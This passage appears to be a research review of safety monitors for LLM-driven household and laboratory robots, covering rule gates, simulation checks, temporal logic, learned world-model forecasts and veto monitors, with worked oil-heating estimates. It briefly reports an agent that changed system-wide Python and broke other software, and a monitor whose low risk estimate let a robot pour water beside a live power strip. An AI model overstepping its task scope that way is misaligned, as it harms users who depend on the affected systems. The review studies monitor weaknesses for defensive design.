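The abstract of *LabGuard* highlights a different result, a fall in unsafe events from 39.5% to 23.8% in a laboratory simulator. Both figures come from runs with a monitor. The rate was 39.5% when a language model without the special training translated the rules, 34.2% with text matching, and 23.8% with the full translator. The comparison is evidence that better translation makes the monitor more effective, but it doesn't measure how much safer the robot is with a monitor than without one.

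A smaller experiment did include runs without a monitor. The researchers set up a pouring task that a poorly performing robot controller was likely to get wrong, and the full system reduced violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per attempt. The part that limits the arm's movements contributed most, reducing violations to 0.9 on its own, so the experiment is better evidence for controlling the arm than for tracking chemicals. All of these tests were simulated.

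### LabEvolver's gate on a real robot

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a real robot arm that prepares solutions. The system builds its first record of the bench from a depth camera, which measures distance as well as colour. A vision-language model identifies the relevant objects, and the system then works out where each one is. As the robot works, an electronic balance and a pH meter measure the solution's mass and acidity, so the record doesn't depend on what a clear liquid looks like.

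Before each action, a gate makes three checks. The interface check tests whether the command is well formed. The procedure check tests whether the action fits the current stage of the experiment, and would stop the robot from picking up the pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. The physical check tests whether the action and any measurement are possible in the current state. The robot proceeds only if the action passes all three. Otherwise the gate reports the problem to the planner, which tries something else.

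In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had the robot bring a solution to about pH 5, using three language models in turn as the planner. When the planners had no experience from earlier trials, the gate blocked 2, 15 and 1 of their proposed actions. When they received lessons from earlier trials, including notes on blocked actions, it blocked 0, 2 and 0. The robot reached the target in all six runs.

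The planners evidently learned to propose fewer actions that the gate would reject. How much safety the gate added is less clear. Many of the blocked actions may have been clumsy rather than dangerous, and counting them leaves out any dangerous actions that the gate let through. To measure the added safety, someone would have to plant known hazards, as the LabGuard researchers did in their scripted scenarios. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people wrote the safety rules, which may not cover new kinds of failure.

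The instruments are the most useful idea for a household robot. Bleach is alkaline, so a pH probe could distinguish a bucket of bleach from one of water, though not from one of another alkaline cleaner. A scale in the robot's wrist could also detect that a supposedly empty bucket was too heavy.

### Safe-SDL's operating limits

A compatibility table gives a yes or no answer for each pair of substances. Some dangers depend on how much of a substance the robot adds and how fast. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a design for automated laboratories, treats both kinds of danger as limits on the state. The laboratory may operate only in states x that satisfy

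cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i,

where each cᵢ expresses one requirement. If a vessel must stay at or below 80 °C, for example, the requirement is T − 80 ≤ 0. Chemical compatibility and the order of steps can be requirements too.

For quantities that change continuously, *Safe-SDL* proposes a control barrier function, which restricts how fast the state may approach a limit. Let h = 80 − T be the remaining margin in degrees. A common form of the rule requires

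dh/dt ≥ −γh,

which means that the temperature may rise by at most γ(80 − T) degrees per minute. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the vessel may warm by 2 °C per minute at 60 °C but only by 0.2 °C per minute at 78 °C. When a command would break the rule, the controller replaces it with the closest command that wouldn't. This works only if the controller has enough influence over the temperature. Turning off a heater does little once a reaction is producing its own heat.

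*Safe-SDL* gives an example in which a planner proposed adding a catalyst all at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, so the system rejected the command. The planner then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which kept the temperature within its limits. Both versions used the same substances, so a compatibility table would have treated them alike. LabGuard missed some scenarios that involved this kind of danger.

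The design also treats each operation as a transaction, much as a bank's database treats a payment. The system locks the containers and equipment involved, tests the operation in a simulation, carries it out, and confirms the result with sensors. The lock keeps other programs from changing a container between the test and the operation.

These safeguards are mostly proposals. *Safe-SDL* supports them with other groups' benchmarks and accounts of existing laboratories. It describes the catalyst case as a real intervention, but one success doesn't show how often the safeguards would miss a danger. The LabGuard and LabEvolver results are limited, but they come from tests of working systems.

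### Why tracking is harder in a home

A laboratory can register its containers. LabGuard starts with a list of containers and their contents, and it accepts only substances it has on file. A site may also handle only a few substances. Drivers delivered five chemicals to the unloading area in Atchison, which makes 10 possible pairs, and the CSB marked nine of them as unsafe. A home with 40 cleaning, gardening and car products has 780 pairs. Many of those products are mixtures sold under brand names, so the robot would first have to find out what is in them.

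Laboratories also have written procedures and manuals, and LabGuard could start from 203 existing rules. A planned experiment lists its steps and quantities in advance. In a home, people pour things without measuring or telling anyone, and a software lock wouldn't stop them from pouring something into a bucket.

These advantages are smaller in practice. Staff in Atchison didn't follow their written procedure, and their acid pipe was still labeled for hydrochloric acid, which the plant had replaced with sulfuric acid in 2009. Even good instruments can leave an error in the record. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated experiment in which a mass spectrometer could not distinguish the intended product from a by-product of the same mass, and the system continued with the wrong material.

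A household could still copy some of this by giving the robot a short list of registered containers and substances. The list could include a bucket that nobody else uses and a small set of cleaners with barcodes that the robot scans before pouring.

Removing one of the ingredients may be the simplest measure. The CSB recommends redesigning equipment when a company can't eliminate a hazard by substitution or a similar change, so substitution comes first. If the robot's cleaners contain no bleach, its descaler has no bleach to react with, whatever order the planner chooses. The remaining danger is bleach that someone else has left in a sink or on the floor, much as an employee in Burlington left the acid.

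## What does running the plan in a simulator add?

A simulator can supply what a list of facts leaves out, such as where objects end up, how long each step takes, how hot things get and how the outcome varies between runs. This can reveal dangers in a plan that passes every check based on the list. However, the simulators researchers use for household robots mostly leave out heat and chemistry. Even a simulator that included heat could mispredict what happens to a pan of oil because of a small error in one number.

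The state tracker flagged the cellar trip because the burner was on and the robot was out of the kitchen. It would have flagged a one-minute trip for the same reason. To distinguish a one-minute trip from a thirteen-minute one, a monitor has to estimate how hot the oil will be when the robot gets back.

### How hot the oil gets

The simplest model treats the pan and the oil as one object with a single temperature T:

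C dT/dt = P − k(T − T₀).

C is the heat capacity, the energy needed to warm the pan and oil by one degree. P is the power they receive from the burner, T₀ is the temperature of the room, and k is the heat they lose per second for each degree above T₀. If the oil starts at room temperature, the solution is

T(t) = T₀ + (P/k)(1 − e^(−kt/C)).

The temperature rises quickly at first and then levels off at T₀ + P/k, where the burner only replaces the heat being lost. The oil reaches its ignition temperature Tᵢ after

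t = −(C/k) ln(1 − k(Tᵢ − T₀)/P)

seconds, provided that k(Tᵢ − T₀) is less than P. Otherwise it never does.

Take C = 1,000 J/K, P = 1,000 W and T₀ = 20 °C. These values are realistic. In cooking-oil fire tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The Character of Residential Cooktop Fires*, measured 1,190 W at the highest setting of a small electric coil, and some of that heat would miss the pan. Their 20 cm steel pan weighed 800 g. With typical specific heats, that pan and 300 g of oil have a combined heat capacity of about 1,000 J/K. Suppose also that the oil ignites at 360 °C. The results for five values of k are:

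| k (W/K) | Temperature levels off at | Time to reach 250 °C | Time to ignite at 360 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 °C | 261 s | 416 s |
| 2 | 520 °C | 308 s | 570 s |
| 2.5 | 420 °C | 342 s | 759 s |
| 3 | 353 °C | 390 s | never |
| 4 | 270 °C | 631 s | never |

The first three levelling-off temperatures are only theoretical, because the oil would catch fire before it reached them.

If k is 2, the oil ignites after nine and a half minutes, while the robot is still on its thirteen-minute trip. If k is 3, the oil stops warming seven degrees short of ignition. The oil ignites only if k is below P/(Tᵢ − T₀) = 1,000/340, or about 2.94 W/K. Near that threshold, other small errors can also change the outcome. With k = 3, a burner that delivered 3% more power would ignite the oil after about 26 minutes. Hu and colleagues' measurement of the coil's power was uncertain by about 3%.

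A household robot is unlikely to know k so precisely. *Investigation of Residential Cooktop Ignition Prevention Technologies* (Hamins, Kim and Bundy, 2018), which reports another set of NIST tests, lists factors that affect heating, including the pan's size, material, thickness and flatness, the amount of oil and the ventilation. Another factor is emissivity, which measures how readily a surface radiates heat on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.997 on the dark parts of a used pan's underside, whereas shiny aluminium is around 0.05.

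If the sides of the 20 cm pan varied that much, they would radiate about 240 W at 350 °C when dark but only 12 W when shiny. That changes k by about 0.7 W/K, which is most of the difference in k between the case that ends in fire and the safe one in the table. A dark underside also absorbs more heat from the burner, which has the opposite effect on the pan's temperature, so even a robot that could see how dirty the pan was might not know whether to raise or lower its forecast.

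A monitor should therefore run the model with a range of plausible values and raise the alarm if any of them leads to a fire. It can also check whether the oil reaches a lower temperature, such as 250 °C, where the result depends less on k. All five pans in the table pass 250 °C within eleven minutes, so the thirteen-minute trip fails this test with any of them. A pan with k above about 4.35 W/K would never reach 250 °C, but its oil wouldn't catch fire either. Japan's standard for gas cooktops uses 250 °C as its limit for a dry pan, while the US standard for electric coils allows an average of 385 °C. Since deep-frying usually needs less than 200 °C, a 250 °C limit should cause few false alarms.

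### One rule, checked on paper and in simulated runs

SENTINEL, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, checks safety rules first on the written plan and then on simulated runs. One of its example rules is that the oven must never be on while kitchen paper is nearby. In temporal logic, this is

G (oven on → ¬ paper near oven).

Suppose a plan has the robot put a roll of kitchen paper on the counter and then turn on the oven. The plan alone doesn't show whether this breaks the rule, because "on the counter" might mean ten centimetres from the oven or two metres. In a simulated run, the roll ends up in a particular place, so the checker can measure its distance from the oven.

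A simulated run also includes the movements between steps. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, the robot picked up a wine bottle and then opened an overhead cabinet. These steps seem harmless when written down, but they caused a collision because the robot was still holding the bottle. In another test, the robot carried a lit candle past a towel. GPT-5 controlled the robot in 100 runs of 20 candle tasks and never completed one safely.

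Because a language model may choose different actions each time, Zhan and colleagues ran each task five times. They combined the runs into a tree, which has a single trunk where the runs agree and splits where they differ. They then put the symbol A, for "on all paths", in front of the rule:

AG (oven on → ¬ paper near oven).

The rule fails if the paper is too close to a hot oven at any point on any branch. Combining the runs also avoids checking their shared parts repeatedly. For 100 runs, this cut the checking time from 18 seconds to 0.8 seconds, not counting the simulation.

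Five runs can easily miss an occasional danger. If a robot has an accident in 10% of its runs, the chance that five independent runs all go well is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A monitor would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss violations and gives no formal guarantee. Their branches come mainly from differences in what the robot does, so a monitor would need additional branches for different values of k to cover the pan of oil.

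These are the results for the five language models that they tested at both levels:

| Model | Safe plans | Plans that were safe and reached the goal | Safe runs | Runs that were safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9% | 86.9% | 67.3% | 51.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 87.7% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.5% | 88.8% | 34.9% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5% | 76.3% | 30.7% | 15.2% |
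| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 84.6% | 26.9% | 11.1% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the safest plans, but only about a third of its runs were safe. Zhan and colleagues attribute much of the drop to execution details, such as the coordinates the model gives the robot, and to movement software that has no safety checks.

However, the drop doesn't measure how many dangers simulation catches that a check of the plan misses. The plans came from the household simulator VirtualHome and the runs from another, AI2-THOR, with different tasks and more detailed rules. A cleaner experiment would check a set of plans and then run those same plans in a simulator. Task length also made a large difference. When GPT-5 worked from text descriptions, 86.4% of its runs on short tasks were safe, compared with 10.3% on long ones.

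Simulated runs also help correct a plan, because the checker can report exactly where a rule failed. Zhan and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.7 revise its work up to three times, with feedback from either SENTINEL or a second copy of the model acting as a judge. SENTINEL's feedback raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, and the judge's raised it by 5.2. The comparison somewhat favours SENTINEL, since its feedback came from the same rules that decided which runs counted as safe. Even so, the judge would make a poor monitor, because it missed nearly 83% of the unsafe runs, either calling them safe or blaming the wrong part.

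### What household simulators leave out

A simulator can reveal only the dangers it models. Farag and colleagues wrote their own text-based simulator for CAPSafe partly because AI2-THOR has trouble representing properties such as whether an object is wet or food has expired. Their simulator includes those properties but leaves out the robot's movement around the house, so it wouldn't show the robot carrying a lit candle past a towel.

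The omission of heat matters more for the kitchen plan. According to Zhan and colleagues, current household simulators lack accurate timing and the detailed physics needed to check exposure to heat. SENTINEL could therefore detect that the burner was still on at the end of the plan, but not that the oil would ignite after 570 seconds.

Robot simulators typically draw flames and smoke as visual effects without calculating how heat spreads, as Wagner, Rao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fire as a Service*. Engineers have accurate fire models, but these can take minutes to hours to compute each second of fire. At one minute per second, simulating ten minutes in the kitchen would take ten hours, which is far too slow for checking a plan before a robot carries it out.

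Wagner and colleagues connected a faster fire model to three existing robot simulators. It returns camera images and heat readings in about a tenth of a second. One of their demonstrations simulates a stove-top fire in a small kitchen. But the robot can't affect the fire once the simulation has started, and Wagner and colleagues leave modeling how different materials burn for future work. The system can therefore estimate how much heat a robot receives as it walks past a fire, but not whether napkins the robot puts beside the burner will catch fire.

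A pan fire can grow quickly, so how it spreads matters. In Hu and colleagues' tests with a 26 cm pan, the flames grew to almost 1.4 metres, high enough to reach cabinets above a stove. The heating equation doesn't help at that stage because it leaves out the heat from the flames.

For chemical reactions, a household simulator may add even less. It could use a table of dangerous pairs, as LabGuard does, and estimate how much liquid the robot would pour or spill, but it would miss any dangerous pair that the table omits.

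### A simulated run before every real one

Some laboratories already require a simulated run before a robot acts. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system that Google researchers built for a robot that transfers liquids between containers. VERID maintains a digital twin, a computer model of the laboratory that it updates as the real equipment works. The twin includes each container's position, shape, contents and fill level.

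An AI agent writes the experiment as a series of short programs. Before each program runs, VERID copies the twin and runs the program on the copy, fast-forwarding through any waiting time. It rejects programs that would, for example, overfill a well, draw liquid from an empty one or pipette into a plate with its lid on. It also checks for collisions and incompatible chemicals. When the agent sends an approved program to the robot, VERID checks it again against the latest state, in case something has changed.

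In one test, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so VERID rejected the move. A state tracker that recorded only the trough's contents would have allowed it. The agent switched to seven tips, which fitted.

That solution caused a problem that the twin did not model. While mixing the dye in the trough, the seven tips picked up a film of dye on their inner walls, which later washed into the samples. Each of those samples received about 41% too much dye. The eighth tip, which had stayed dry, seemed to be delivering too little. The agent found the cause by repeating the experiment with a different tip left dry.

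In an earlier test, the agent tried to dilute dyes by half at each step. Dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells, so the robot carried forward about 70% of it each time instead of 50%. Both programs were possible in the twin, but the results were still wrong.

These mistakes only spoiled measurements, because the experiments used food colouring and water. The experiments therefore did not test whether VERID's chemical rules prevent dangerous reactions. They are better evidence that a simulated run can prevent spills, collisions and wasted material. A household version could check whether a bucket will overflow or a box will fit beside a door, if the robot had good enough measurements of the room.

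### Does a rough estimate help?

One objection is that rehearsing a physical plan in a simulator is a much weaker safeguard than testing software before it runs. An engineer can often test a program on an exact copy of its target system, because that system consists of data, and can restore a backup if something goes wrong. Nobody can copy a kitchen exactly or separate bleach from descaler once they have reacted. A simulated run only estimates what will happen, and an error in the estimate may go unnoticed until the robot causes an accident.

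Zhan and colleagues compared simulation with reality on a small scale by having a robot arm heat food in a microwave that already contained an aluminium can. The real arm also left the can inside when it followed the plan that their checker had rejected in simulation, and it removed the can when it followed the approved plan. However, this agreement concerned the order of the steps, which is the same in simulation and in reality. They don't regard it as evidence that simulated movements or physics match the real world, and have yet to test that on a large scale.

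A rough estimate can settle the question if the margin is large enough. Suppose the robot turns on the burner under a cold pan and leaves for two minutes. To be pessimistic, assume a light aluminium pan with only 50 g of oil, similar to one that Hamins and colleagues tested. Together, the pan and oil have a heat capacity of about 550 J/K. Assume also that the full 1,190 W reaches the pan and no heat escapes. The oil would reach only about 280 °C after two minutes. The monitor can therefore rule out a fire on this trip without knowing k, although it might still object to leaving oil that hot.

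Rough forecasts can also be good enough to compare two plans. Wagner and colleagues planned three routes for a robot through a room with three fires. They first predicted the most intense heat on each route from an averaged map of the room, and then measured it by moving a virtual sensor along the route:

| Route | Predicted peak heat (kW/m²) | Measured peak heat (kW/m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 11.3 m, between two fires | 55.8 | 8.4 |
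| 16.9 m, through a wider gap | 16.7 | 3.7 |
| 29.0 m, around all three | 15.0 | 2.6 |

The predictions were between four and seven times too high, as expected for theoretical maximums. They still put the routes in the right order, so a planner using them to pick the coolest route would have chosen correctly. But a monitor using them to enforce a limit of 10 kW/m² would have blocked all three routes, although the sensor never measured that much heat on any of them. The predictions and the sensor readings both came from simulation, so they don't show how well either would match a real fire.

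A margin protects only against errors in quantities the simulator includes. Trying many values of k would cover a dirty pan or a draught, but no range of pipetting volumes would have revealed the film of dye in VERID's tips, because the twin didn't model the film. A monitor that simulates the plan still needs the state tracker's rules for dangers the simulator leaves out, such as the reaction between bleach and descaler.

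A device on the stove can provide the margin for the oil without a forecast. Hamins and colleagues tested cooktops with temperature sensors that reduce or shut off the heat when the pan gets too hot. Some worked more reliably than others, but the tests showed that they can prevent oil fires on both gas and electric stoves. With a reliable one, the robot could be slow on the stairs, and the monitor wouldn't need a value for k.

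## Can learned world models foresee the danger?

Learned world models can predict some dangers about a second ahead, such as an object slipping from a robot's grip. Forecasts that reach several actions ahead miss more dangers. In a test with four language models, letting forecasts block a household robot's actions didn't make the robot consistently safer.

A simulator computes an action's effects using rules that people wrote. A world model predicts what tends to follow an action using patterns learned from examples, such as videos, text or earlier runs. It might therefore catch effects that no programmer thought to include, like the film of dye in VERID's pipette tips. In the earlier notation, a world model supplies the transition rule M but not H, the set of hazardous states, so a monitor still needs a way to decide whether a predicted state is dangerous.

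### From a forecast to a veto

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a monitor of this kind for AI agents that operate a computer. Its world model is a language model that makes its predictions in words. The monitor works in a loop:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The world model receives the action, the state of the screen, the task, the most recent steps and a list of written policies. It predicts the immediate change and the longer-term effect on the task.
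3. The world model lists the policies that this outcome would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise it receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else, up to a maximum number of attempts.

A household robot might propose going to the cellar while oil is heating on a burner. The immediate forecast would be that the robot is downstairs with the burner still on, and the longer-term forecast would be that the oil overheats with nobody there. If a policy prohibited leaving hot oil unattended, the monitor would send the action back with advice to switch off the burner first.

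Chen, Liao and colleagues observed a similar case on a computer. An agent setting up a Python project changed the system-wide version of Python. This solved the immediate problem but broke other software that depended on the old version.

SafePred describes the longer-term effect in a single prediction. If it instead predicted each state from the one before, errors would accumulate. A model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently, would get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

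On 100 computer tasks, the agent complied with the policies in 87 without a monitor, 93 with a monitor that judged only the current state, and 99 with SafePred. The agent also completed more tasks with SafePred, 35 instead of 22. SafePred roughly tripled the running time and nearly doubled the number of tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes).

The evidence on delayed dangers is weaker. Of the 100 tasks, 44 carried risks that would appear only later. The agent complied in 41 of those without a monitor and in all 44 with SafePred, an improvement of three tasks. The paper gives a completion rate of 35% for this group, but that appears to be the figure for all 100 tasks. The other results imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, one more than without a monitor.

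### Counting what usually happens next

A monitor can also forecast by counting. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, track a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state. If state i occurred nᵢ times in recorded runs and state j came next nᵢⱼ times, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

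P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of states that can follow i. Adding one to each count keeps a possible move from getting a probability of zero just because it didn't occur in the recorded runs. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state.

The probability u(i) of ever reaching an unsafe state from state i satisfies

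u(i) = Σⱼ P(j | i) u(j),

where u is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a state from which the robot can't reach one. Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with the burner on. It next switches the burner off with probability 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2. Once away, it returns in time with probability 0.7 and stays away too long with probability 0.3. With these invented numbers, the chance of a violation is about 7% from the kitchen and 35% from outside it. A monitor that required a 90% chance of staying safe would leave the robot alone at the stove and intervene once it had left.

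Wang, Wei and colleagues learned a chain from 30 runs of each household task, with GPT-4o mini controlling a simulated robot. They then compared two responses to a predicted violation, both with the 90% threshold:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warn the planner and let it try again | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Halt the robot | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Halting prevented nearly all the unsafe runs, but largely by leaving the chores unfinished. The choice of threshold matters just as much. In simulated driving, a 30% threshold caused no false alarms in a set of safe scenarios, and the warnings came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds before a violation. A 50% threshold flagged 75% of the safe scenarios, and a 70% threshold flagged all of them.

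ProbGuard estimates the likelihood of a known danger but, like a state tracker, covers only the unsafe states and facts that somebody has specified. It also needs earlier runs of the task, and a household robot that writes new plans every day may not have 30 of them. The household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to formally guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the estimate is within 10 percentage points of the true probability.

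### Forecasts in pictures

A video world model takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements, and generates the images that should follow. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team used one to test robots without running them. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 and compared its results with more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot.

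The generated videos correctly ranked eight versions of the robot's control model by success rate. The team then changed the scenes in four ways, such as adding unfamiliar objects. For the best version, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. But the predicted rates were lower than the real ones, so the videos are more useful for comparing control models than for estimating how often one will fail.

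The team looked for dangers by editing hazards into pictures of the robot's workspace. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same when the team recreated the scenes with props. These matches show that a generated video can reveal a real danger. They don't measure how often the videos miss dangers or raise false alarms, and the correlation of 0.86 is for task success, not safety.

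Each video covered only eight seconds. That is long enough to show a collision with a hand, but in the earlier example the oil took more than nine minutes to ignite. Objects also sometimes appeared from nowhere, and people had to score the videos.

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses video forecasts while the robot works. Before each series of movements, about a second long, part of the robot's own control model generates images of the predicted outcome. A small separate network uses these images, the current view and the planned movements to estimate the risk. If the risk is too high, the robot backs away and tries again.

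Shan and colleagues trained the network on about 25,000 examples, nearly all simulated, and labelled each by what happened when the robot carried out the movements, such as a collision or a dropped object. On 1,352 new examples, the network scored 92.1% for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe movements allowed. On four tasks absent from its training, it scored 75.9%.

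They also tested whether the check prevented accidents:

| Test | No check | Check without forecast images | Full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 simulated trials | 27.0% hazardous | 16.8% | 10.8% |
| 60 staged runs of a real robot arm | 43 hazardous | 13 | 6 |

The middle column separates the benefit of the forecast from that of the risk network. Much of the improvement came without the images, but adding them helped further, especially with objects that slip or fall. This is good evidence that learned forecasts can prevent some physical accidents, although only those that happen within about a second.

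Even an accurate video model may miss a rare accident during a safety check. Suppose that dropping an open bag of coffee beans causes a spill 2% of the time. One generated video will usually show no spill, and a monitor would need 149 independent videos for a 95% chance of seeing at least one spill. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that the most likely future may not be the one that should determine the action.

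*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for the rare outcome. Its video models start from random noise, which determines the resulting video. The method adjusts the noise until a vision-language model detects a named event, such as "the coffee beans spill", while keeping the noise statistically ordinary so that the video remains plausible. This raised the share of serious outcomes detected from 54% to 94%. But someone had to name the event first, so the method is better at finding a suspected danger than one nobody has considered.

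### What happened when forecasts could block actions

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether forecasts help an agent act safely. In the first of three arrangements, the agent had no external forecasts. In the second, it could request a forecast and could ignore it. In the third, a monitor used forecasts to check proposed actions and could veto them, as in SafePred. The same language model normally served as both planner and world model.

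The household tasks came from IS-Bench, in which planners choose one step at a time. These are the shares of runs that Zhao and colleagues confirmed as both successful and safe:

| Model | No forecast | Optional forecast | Forecast with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.38% | 20.00% | 32.98% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.29% | 28.86% | 21.15% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.50% | 22.00% | 26.00% |
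| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.98% | 24.22% | 22.36% |

The veto appears to have helped Gemini, hurt GLM and made little difference to the other two. It also used about three times as many tokens per task, averaging 140,806 compared with 44,681 without forecasts.

Gemini's improvement is less certain than it looks, because the percentages cover only the runs that Zhao and colleagues scored. They work out to 32 safe successes in 157 runs without forecasts and 31 in 94 with the veto. The improvement is probably real if the runs missing from the second group were a random selection, but there may have been none if most of those runs would have gone wrong.

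The other differences could easily be chance. IS-Bench has 161 scenarios, and if each arrangement ran once on each scenario, a difference of up to about nine percentage points would be unsurprising. For example, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 5.5 points lower with optional forecasts than without forecasts, even though it never requested one. The other models requested forecasts in at most 16% of their household runs, so the optional arrangement barely tested forecasting.

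The veto did better on digital tasks, which were office-type workflows with limits on accessing and sharing information. It raised the safety scores of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. But three of them completed less of their work, and token use rose more than sixfold. The digital limits may be easier for a language model to apply because they concern things already expressed as text, such as who may read a file.

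One household run shows how a correct forecast can fail to prevent a dangerous action. A robot was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked it and recommended switching the strip off, but the simulator didn't allow that. Although the strip was still live when the robot proposed pouring again, the world model put the risk at only 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the robot poured the water.

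### Accuracy and the horizon

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately from the agents' decisions. They gave seven models the situation and the next action from recorded runs, and the models predicted whether a particular action would be risky. This was either the next action or a later one, up to two actions after it in household tasks and up to five in digital tasks.

Several models caught a much smaller share of risky actions when looking beyond the next action. The decline wasn't steady, and some models recovered slightly at the longest horizons. Overall accuracy often changed much less, so a buyer judging such a monitor by its accuracy could miss the drop.

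Accuracy can hide missed dangers because most actions are safe. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a model that never raises an alarm is 95% accurate but catches none of them. A model that catches one risky action and raises no false alarms is 96% accurate, but its recall, the share of risky actions caught, is 20%. Researchers testing a safety forecast should therefore report recall and false alarms separately.

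Longer horizons were harder partly because the model had to predict what the agent would do next. A monitor with the whole plan would already have the agent's actions, but it would still have to predict the effects of each step correctly. The results therefore apply most directly to robots that decide as they go.

### Corrupted forecasts and exact ones

In another set of tests, Zhao and colleagues deliberately altered the forecasts. These tests used only digital tasks, so they are indirect evidence about household robots. The results for Qwen3.5-27B, on scales from 0 to 100, were:

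| What the monitor used | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast or veto | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The safety gain remained even when the explanation was irrelevant. The forecast could still have been useful, because the monitor kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky and could still block it. The agent didn't receive the actual reason, which is probably why it completed less of its work.

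With the forecast reversed, the monitor tended to block actions it predicted were safe and allow those it predicted were risky. The safety score was still higher, apparently because an agent that can do very little breaks few rules. Doing so little would be a poor safety strategy in a kitchen, where a robot sometimes has to act to prevent harm, for example by turning off a burner. The pattern also varied between models. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, removing, replacing or garbling the explanation lowered both safety and completion.

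A sandbox is a separate copy of the system in which the monitor can try an action and observe the result. This removes errors in predicting an action's immediate effect, but it didn't make whole runs safe. Qwen's and GLM's safety scores were about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Gemini's rose from 72.2 to 82.4, so exact information can help, but violations remained.

The sandbox used the available safety checks to test what one action did from one state. It didn't establish that the agent would still have a safe way to continue. Even a perfect forecast of one action doesn't cover what happens after it. The trip to the cellar has the same problem, because the robot passes the point of no return while gathering vegetables, before anything is burning.

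### Dangers that nobody wrote a rule for

The strongest reason to use a world model is that it might catch dangers that the state tracker's rules don't cover. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), a position paper, argues that robots must stay safe in unfamiliar situations and account for indirect consequences and lasting physical effects. Designers can't list all of these situations and effects in advance.

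A world model could make a tracker's list of dangerous combinations much shorter. The tracker needs one entry for bleach and acid, another for bleach and ammonia, and so on. If a world model could predict which mixtures release poisonous gas, a single rule against poisonous gas near people would cover them all. Designers would still have to specify the harms, but there are far fewer kinds of harm than ways to cause harm.

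There is some evidence that learned world models can foresee danger. On the four tasks absent from its training, the check in *WAtcher* reduced hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%, without anyone writing rules for those tasks. But the network had learned about collisions and falls from other tasks, so the experiment shows that it can recognise familiar kinds of accident in new tasks, which is easier than foreseeing a new kind.

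The household forecasts that Zhao and colleagues tested are closer to what the argument requires, but the results are less encouraging. Models given only general safety guidance, instead of the rules for the task, often missed risky actions even when their overall accuracy was high. A likely reason for such failures in video models, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), is that their training data covers rare dangers poorly. Ma and colleagues add that better calibrated probabilities can't help with a hazard the model doesn't represent at all.

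A separate world model may also add little if the planner already has the same knowledge. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs without forecasts, the planner switched off an electric fan before wiping it because it had identified the risk of electric shock. In the digital tasks, the veto still improved safety when a different language model made the forecasts for Qwen, but by less than when Qwen made its own.

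Language models have probably learned that bleach and acid make chlorine, since it is a common household warning. A world model might still fail to predict the chlorine in the kitchen plan, where the bleach went into the bucket four steps earlier and nobody had supplied a rule about it. Researchers could test this by withholding every rule about a hazard, putting the hazard in long household plans, and counting how often the model predicts it and how often it raises false alarms on similar safe plans.

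## How early must the monitor step in, and what should it do?

A monitor must step in while the robot can still prevent the harm, which may be minutes before anything in the room looks dangerous. Engineers can find the latest safe moment by working backwards from the accident. Learned versions of that calculation have prevented spills and kept blocks from toppling in tests that lasted seconds. The right response depends on the danger, and stopping the robot sometimes makes things worse.

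### The last moment to turn back

According to the heating equation, the pan of oil ignites after 570 seconds. If the robot is in the cellar and needs 120 seconds to climb the stairs, cross the kitchen and switch off the burner, it must turn back by the point of no return, at 570 − 120 = 450 seconds.

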